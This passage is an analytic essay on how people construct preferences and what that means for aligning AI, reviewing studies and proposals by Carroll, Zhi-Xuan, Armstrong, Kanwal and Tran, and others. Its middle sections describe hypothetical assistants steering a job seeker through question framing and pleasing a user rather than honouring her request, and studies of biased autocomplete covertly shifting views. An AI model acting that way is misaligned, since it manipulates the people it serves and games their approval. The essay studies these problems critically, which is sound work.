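That is a large effect for five minutes, but most of it seems to come from people turning away from AI after talking to a stranger, not from people warming to AI. Among the 529 people who talked to the AI, 68% had chosen it beforehand, and that share barely changed. Among the 415 who talked to a stranger, 62% had initially chosen the AI, and this fell by about 17 points. The two questions weren't quite the same, since the second concerned a future experience.

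The random assignment shows that the conversations affected people's choices, but not that anyone's preference became less authentic. Participants found the AI more supportive, and strangers less judgmental, than they had expected. Plott could say that they were discovering what they liked by trying it.

Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day experiment with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. At the start and end, participants said whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose a human. Across all participants, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The changes depended on what the researchers had told people to talk about:

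| Daily conversations | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal topics | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Any topic | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal topics | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The middle group is closest to ordinary use. Only about a tenth of its conversations were mainly about emotional support, yet the share choosing AI rose nearly as much as in the group with personal topics. Its preference for humans fell, but not reliably more than in the non-personal group. A large share of the 2,539 people who enrolled in the experiment dropped out, and it recorded what people said they would choose rather than whom they turned to.

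An assistant can change people's answers through its suggestions as well as through experience. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues, including the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions. They used an autocomplete tool whose suggestions the researchers had biased towards one side. In a survey afterwards, participants' attitudes had moved towards that side, by about half a point on a five-point scale according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Attitudes shifted even when people did not accept the suggested text.

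This is harder to describe as people discovering their own views, because the researchers chose which side the suggestions took. Some participants may have read an argument they found convincing, but most didn't notice the bias. Williams-Ceci told Neuroscience News, in *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, that neither warning people beforehand nor debriefing them afterwards reduced the effect. This is a problem for anyone who hopes disclosure alone will make an assistant's influence acceptable.

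Query theory suggests one way autocomplete could have this effect. If a suggestion brings one side's reasons to mind first, the writer may have more trouble thinking of the other side's. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports a finding that fits this explanation. People who saw AI suggestions on a topic were more likely to include that topic in their finished essays, even after the researchers accounted for text the writers had accepted directly.

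None of these results shows how much people would give up to keep a preference that an assistant had encouraged. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) includes a useful measure of this. Participants chose an e-book from a real catalogue, some while talking to a chatbot told to promote sponsored titles. They could then keep their book or take $1 instead. A person who gives up a sponsored book for a dollar may have followed the chatbot's advice without coming to want the book very much.

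### Does each moment have a reward function?

Carroll and colleagues doubt that people have a single true reward function that covers all their changing selves. In their model, Bob's preferences change, but he has a definite reward function at every moment. The last umpire's doubt also applies to a single moment. Before anyone asks Nora about the two job offers, she may have no ranking of them for the model to record.

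Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward function as whatever a state-of-the-art learning method would output for someone in that cognitive state. By this definition Nora always has one, because the method always outputs something. But the definition doesn't specify which method to use, and the output will be that she prefers job A if she is offered choices, but job B if she is asked to name a matching salary.

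The model can represent part of this problem if we treat each question as one of the machine's actions. Choosing puts Nora in one cognitive state and naming a salary puts her in another. With invented rewards, we get:

| Nora's cognitive state | Present job | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After choosing | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| After naming a salary | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Before either question | 0 | ? | ? |

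Suppose engineers train a recruitment assistant to place people in jobs they are pleased with, and job B is easier to arrange. The assistant could learn to ask Nora for a salary figure instead of offering her a choice. She would answer honestly and the assistant would tell her nothing false, but she would end up with job B because it was easier to arrange.

The first two rows are an ordinary case of normative ambiguity, except that the change takes minutes instead of years. The third row is harder to fit in, because an objective based on Nora's initial reward has no values for these two jobs. An objective based on how her views would develop without the machine has the same problem if nobody else ever asks her. An engineer could fill both gaps with the same number, but this would wrongly record her as indifferent between the jobs.

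In *Constructive Alignment* (2026), Kanwal and Tran draw on Slovic's work to argue that eliciting a preference already intervenes in how it forms. They want designers to govern that process, and Carroll and colleagues' model shows why governing it requires value judgements.

### Helping people without settling the question

Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic despite their results. They point out that people have no agreed theory of how to help someone whose preferences change, yet they usually help one another in ways they find acceptable. AI assistants might be able to do the same without a perfect objective.

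Nora's case supports them. In both cognitive states she can reach by answering, she ranks both offers above her present job. ParetoUD would therefore allow the assistant to help her accept either one. It doesn't determine which, but a friend could also help her leave a job she disliked without knowing whether she had already ranked the alternatives.

In harder cases, Epstein and Peters suggest that doctors describe the options from more than one perspective and ask themselves how their own feelings may have biased the patient. A doctor might mention that a 10% risk seems large to some people and small to others, or that most people with a colostomy report a high quality of life. This advice is useful whether the patient is discovering a preference or forming one, but Epstein and Peters present it as suggestions that still need testing. They also say that existing guidance doesn't cover how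 to recognise when a patient's preference has formed well or badly.

A writing assistant used by millions of people can push all of them in the same direction. Human helpers such as doctors also have biases, but these vary from doctor to doctor, and a patient can ask for a second opinion. The Science News article *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility that a biased model could sway a whole population's position on a policy.

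Training a machine to achieve acceptability is also risky. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and is truly content with the help she received. Her approval can't show that the help was acceptable, because the assistant produced the approval too. Her original request is better evidence, but if the assistant treats it as final, she can't change her mind later, even for good reasons.

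## Proposals that do not aim at a hidden utility function

Designers who accept that people form many of their preferences while answering questions about them must still give an AI system something to aim at. Researchers have proposed aiming at the values behind preferences, building a utility function openly, limiting how far a system may influence people, and training on written principles.

These proposals are still the exception in published research. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Of these, 79% did not define values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% relied on some form of utility maximisation. Only 9% based values on principles. The sample leans towards RLHF because the researchers collected papers that cite four influential papers, most of them about training on human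 feedback. They also report that 53% of the papers treated values as static, but this figure is unreliable because the people classifying the papers agreed on that question only 51% of the time.

### Preferences as evidence

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people build preferences out of values, norms and reasons. It therefore treats preferences as evidence about these things, not as the target of alignment. Suppose Nora ranks job B above job A because of B's short commute, and the company offering A then lets her work from home. A machine would need her reason, and not only her ranking, to predict that she may now want A.

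They model a decision in three stages. One of their examples is a person choosing between staying in a democratic country, where the person faces a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

1. *Evaluate*: each value ranks the options separately. Political freedom favours staying, and material security favours leaving.
2. *Commensurate*: the person weighs the values against each other, as far as they can in that context. They may arrive at a ranking or leave the two countries unranked.
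3. *Decide*: the person acts on whatever ranking they have.

In this model, people construct preferences mainly in the middle stage. Nora may give salary more weight when she chooses than when she names a matching salary, even though neither of her two values has changed. A model with a single fixed θ would have to treat at least one of her answers as an error.

A machine would have to infer all three stages from what people do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that decisions alone may not reveal enough, and suggest using language models, which learn from human text roughly what words like "helpful" mean. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is a problem here too, since a model with more parts can fit the same behaviour in more ways. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope to narrow the possibilities by assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort. This rules out the possibility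 that a person always does the worst thing, but it doesn't settle preference reversals, because choosing the likelier win and pricing a bet by adjusting downwards from its prize are both sensible ways to save effort.

One proposal for AI that serves a single user is to keep reward functions for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade cost against quality. A general assistant that helps someone for years should instead meet the standards of a good assistant. It doesn't presume to know what the person wants, leaves hard choices to them, lets their values change without manipulating them, and refuses to harm others. If the person in the example asked for help choosing between the two countries, it would tell them about both without claiming to know which was better.

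Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that RLHF already works somewhat like this, however engineers describe it. Annotators typically judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether they would want it for themselves. Engineers can use these judgements without assuming that an annotator has a reward function covering her whole life.

However, an assistant cannot leave a choice entirely to the user. It has to describe one of the countries first and select which facts to mention, and this can shape the decision, as Epstein and Peters observed of doctors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect society to decide collectively on the standards for a good assistant. That means asking people what good assistance is, and their answers may depend on how the question is asked, just as their preferences do.

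### Agreement instead of a sum

When an AI system serves many people, one common proposal is to maximise a weighted sum of their utilities:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The economist John Harsanyi proved that a system must maximize a weighted sum of people's utilities if the system and all the people satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and share the same beliefs, and if the system prefers any outcome that everyone prefers. The theorem therefore applies only if each person has a utility function.

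Zhi-Xuan and colleagues illustrate another difficulty using the example of a language model that can reproduce copyrighted short stories. Most users say they would enjoy having one. Suppose that 1,000 readers would each gain 1 unit of utility and 20 authors would each lose 30 (invented figures). The total is 1,000 − 600 = 400, so a system that maximises total utility will copy the stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the authors might instead have a veto. One could justify the veto as respect for the authors, or as a policy that everyone would prefer once they understood its advantages and disadvantages.

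More generally, they want the people affected by each kind of AI system to negotiate standards for it, much as drivers share rules of the road. This approach is *contractualist*, meaning it justifies rules by what people could agree to. It doesn't require anyone to rank every outcome on a single scale.

People may fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people who disagree can often each use a system that suits them, as long as these systems do little harm to others. They also think that people will find it far easier to agree on some rules than on how to compare everyone's preferences. Where actual negotiation is impractical, they suggest that designers could use the rules that people *would* agree to. This last suggestion has a similar problem to assuming a hidden utility function. If the result of a negotiation depends on which proposal comes first, there are several hypothetical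 agreements, and a designer has to pick one.

### Building a utility function on purpose

Stuart Armstrong, who helped prove that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's reward function, still wants to give machines a utility function for each person. In the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he describes constructing it from *partial preferences*. Someone going to the cinema, for example, might prefer to take a friend. Their mental model of the evening contains the film, themselves and the friend, and leaves out almost everything else.

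His plan has roughly four steps:

1. Find the person's partial preferences at a particular time. Since asking a question can create a preference, Armstrong would use short hypothetical questions that disturb the person as little as possible.
2. Extend each partial preference to situations the person hasn't considered, and give it a weight.
3. Adjust the weights using *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about one's own preferences, such as wanting to be more generous.
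4. Combine everything into a utility function. By default, the machine adds up preferences about the world but combines preferences about the person's own identity more cautiously, so that none of them loses too much.

*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes a process in which the machine starts with the highest level of meta-preferences and works down. The result at each level can change the procedure for the next.

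Armstrong doesn't claim that people already have utility functions, but he wants to construct one because he expects it to be stable. Inconsistent preferences can make people lose things they value, as in a money pump, so he thinks people who gain more control over their own minds will become more consistent anyway. He would rather build a stable utility function now than let preferences drift in a direction nobody controls. This argument supports consistency in general, but not the particular function his procedure produces.

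People could also reach consistency by reflecting until their preferences and meta-preferences all fit together. Armstrong rejects this because very simple preferences are the easiest to make consistent, and people might discard much of what they care about in the process. He prefers a messier result that preserves more of what they started with.

The default rules ensure that the procedure always gives an answer, and they can also determine what the answer is. Suppose Nora wants to be a good provider for her children and a parent who is home for dinner. The scores here are invented, and taking the lower score is a crude version of Armstrong's cautious rule:

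| | Good provider | Home for dinner | Sum | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 10 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Job B | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

If the designer classifies both as preferences about the world, the machine adds the scores and picks job A. If the designer classifies them as preferences about Nora's identity, it picks job B. Her meta-preferences could override the default, but only if she has relevant ones.

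Armstrong accepts that his method depends on some arbitrary choices. He hopes they won't matter much, because any reasonable version of the method would avoid disasters. If a machine concluded that it should end all human contact because contact sometimes hurts, most people's strong preferences against loneliness would count heavily against the plan. This is a plausible defence against catastrophe, but it gives Nora no reason to accept the machine's choice of job.

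Gregory and colleagues also built utility functions that they didn't believe people already had, but they let the client resolve any conflicts, whereas Armstrong leaves most conflicts to default rules and weights. He recognises that people tend to object when a machine tells them what they really want, and suggests involving them in the construction. He also raises the possibility that a machine could subtly steer people towards a result that seemed safe. Decision analysts would have trouble defending such steering, since they justify a constructed value by the client's part in making it.

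Situations that nobody has considered are the hardest part of the plan. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Armstrong imagines an elected leader who starts to act like an authoritarian. People believe in resisting tyrants and in putting up with bad governments until the next election, but they may have no preference about a case that has features of both. By 2022 he was studying how to extend concepts when the framework behind them breaks down. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he said that physicists had done this with energy, since relativity changed the concept somewhat but left it clearly continuous with the old one. Physicists could test their new concept by experiment, but nobody has a comparable test for the right way to extend "tyranny".

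### Which value is wiser?

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument against preferences beyond AI systems to companies, markets and governments. For example, a user wants meaningful connection, but the recommender system measures engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. A record of what people choose can't correct this, because it mixes their values with impulses, addictions and social pressure. Someone who puts work before relationships leaves the same record whether they are ambitious or pressured by others.

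One proposal is to use *thick models of value*, which specify what may count as a value and how values relate to one another, without specifying which values people should have. A model might exclude things, such as wealth, that people want only as a means to something else. It might also record when one value improves on another, perhaps by correcting an omission.

Their main example comes from *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues. Participants considered how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A language model interviewed them about what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. Some who at first wanted to tell her that the Bible forbids abortion came to focus on whether she could talk to trusted mentors with more life experience. Asking for preferences would have split the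 participants over what she should do, and asking for principles might have produced slogans such as "pro-life" and "pro-choice".

Participants then judged whether someone becomes wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation. The researchers combined these judgements into a *moral graph*, in which each link records a context, a value, and another value that people consider wiser. The result can differ from a vote. Suppose 50 people start with kindness, 30 with access to mentors and 20 with the girl's own faith and conscience (invented figures). Kindness would win a vote, but if most participants think it wiser to move from kindness to mentors, and from mentors to conscience, then conscience ranks highest in the graph.

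Edelman and colleagues report that 89% of a representative sample of Americans agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win, which is impressive on such a divisive subject. This shows that people accepted the procedure, as members of the German public did in Keeney and colleagues' forums, but it does not show that the interviews uncovered values people already held.

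The interviewer may have helped to create those values. Edelman and colleagues themselves warn that long conversations with an AI system make it hard to tell what users would have said unprompted from suggestions they merely accepted. They make this objection to methods that record values as ordinary text, but it also applies to an interview by a language model. They would presumably reply that the format filters out slogans and passing wishes. But the format can't show whether the participant who ended up talking about mentors had cared about them before the interview.

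Edelman and colleagues also want to use thick models to redesign institutions. For example, an AI intermediary could negotiate on behalf of thousands of gym members and pay the gym according to the members' lasting vitality instead of a fixed fee. Someone would have to measure vitality, and a gym paid this way would have a reason to influence what its members report. Edelman and colleagues describe work on thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

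### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran raise a related objection, that *Full-Stack Alignment* specifies what good alignment would look like but provides no mechanism for producing it. Their proposal, Constructive Alignment, adds constraints to a model of changing preferences like the one Carroll and colleagues used. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. They also separate what the machine does from how the interaction is set up, including how options are framed and questions are asked. In their terms, asking Nora for a salary figure instead of a choice changes the set-up, which designers can regulate directly.

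A system may pursue a person's well-being only within five constraints:

| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The system doesn't set the layers against each other for long |
| Reflective endorsement | The person, looking back, doesn't reject what happened |
| Bounded influence | Preferences don't move too far from where they would otherwise have gone |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that affect preferences don't get worse |
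| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less the system knows about what someone wants, the more it keeps their options open |

Inner coherence would matter to a parent who takes on extra work to support their family and then hardly sees them. A system that helped the parent earn still more would serve the goal of earning but undermine the commitment to the family behind it. A better system might help the parent reconsider the goal.

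For bounded influence, Kanwal and Tran compare the person's expected preferences under the system with those under a *baseline*, such as minimal intervention. If Δ(t) is the gap between the two at time t, the system must satisfy

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step

where B is the total influence allowed and δ is the largest gap allowed at any time. One of their examples is a recommender system that shows more and more short, exciting clips until people lose interest in anything long. Suppose we measure the share of viewing time that a user wants to spend on long films (all figures invented):

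| Month | With the recommender | Baseline: no recommender | Baseline: a rival app |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 50% | 47% |
| 2 | 45% | 50% | 44% |
| 3 | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Sum of gaps | | 17 points | 2 points |

If B is 10 points, the recommender exceeds the limit when compared with no recommender, but is well within it when compared with the rival app. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that choosing baselines and limits involves value judgements, and they consider it an advantage of their framework that designers have to state these openly. They add that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

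Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as the final reward that Carroll and colleagues examined, because the person looking back has preferences that the system helped form. The limit on influence reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The proposal also keeps a hidden target. Within the constraints, the system maximises R*, which Kanwal and Tran define as the person's "true experienced well-being", including objective flourishing and the satisfaction of preferences. The system can't observe R* and has to estimate it from behaviour, feedback and language. Assuming that R* exists is a weaker assumption than a hidden preference ordering, because a person could have a definite level of well-being without having a complete ranking of options. But R* still depends partly on the person's preferences, and errors in estimating it would be as hard to detect as errors in estimating a reward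 function.

### Written principles

AI companies already use written principles as another alternative. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model criticises its own answers against a set of principles and revises them, and engineers then train it on the revisions. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. Written principles exist before any user asks a question, so a company can train on them without assuming that users have hidden reward functions.

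Principles still need interpretation. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a student who asks a model for the answers to a take-home exam, when the model has been told to be helpful. The model could supply the answers, which would help the student pass. It could refuse, which would help the student learn, or it could explain the concepts and leave the student to finish the exam. The instruction doesn't determine which of these is most helpful. Adding "but be safe" after something goes wrong may lead the model to refuse all medical questions. Consulting the public doesn't necessarily make principles more precise, since one consultation produced the statement "The AI should be fun".

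Someone therefore has to judge which answers comply with the principles, and their judgment may depend on the response mode, as it did for the language models in Feng and colleagues' study. So training on principles moves part of the problem from users to whoever writes the principles and whoever applies them.

Judging answers against written principles may still be worthwhile. "Does this answer do the student's exam for them?" is a narrower question than "Which answer do you prefer?", and judges are more likely to understand it in the same way. Critics can also read a published principle and argue against it, which they can't do with the weights of a reward model. Edelman and colleagues contrast bare text with law, which has precedents and procedures for interpretation. A company could likewise publish its decisions on hard cases, along with the reasons. Later judges would then have more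 guidance, although the earliest decisions might be as arbitrary as the first price in Ariely and colleagues' experiments.

### Are values steadier than preferences?

All of these proposals need people to say what they value, or why, and people may construct those answers too. The students in Simon and colleagues' job experiments, for example, temporarily changed how they rated commutes and offices. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) cites the political scientist John Zaller's view that people have a range of considerations on a political issue, rather than a single true attitude, and answer from whichever ones are salient at the time. If values work like this, two careful interviews could produce different moral graphs.

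Some research suggests that values are steadier. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that people in many cultures organise their values around a few shared dimensions, such as security, achievement and benevolence, and that these values last. According to Smart and colleagues, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz holds that there is a fixed set of basic values and that adults' values tend not to change. Smart and colleagues side with critics who think that a value's meaning depends on the situation, citing supporting psychological and ethnographic work.

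Values that last for years could still vary with how researchers ask about them. Someone could answer the same questionnaire identically every year and still give different answers in an interview. To test this directly, researchers could randomly assign similar people to rate their values, choose between them, or discuss them with an interviewer, and then compare the results. They could run the same test on preferences about specific options to see whether values or preferences vary more.

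Even if Nora's values were perfectly steady, they might not fix the rate at which she would trade money for free time. A machine could then use her values to rule out a job with lower pay and a longer commute than A, but not to determine whether she should take A or B.
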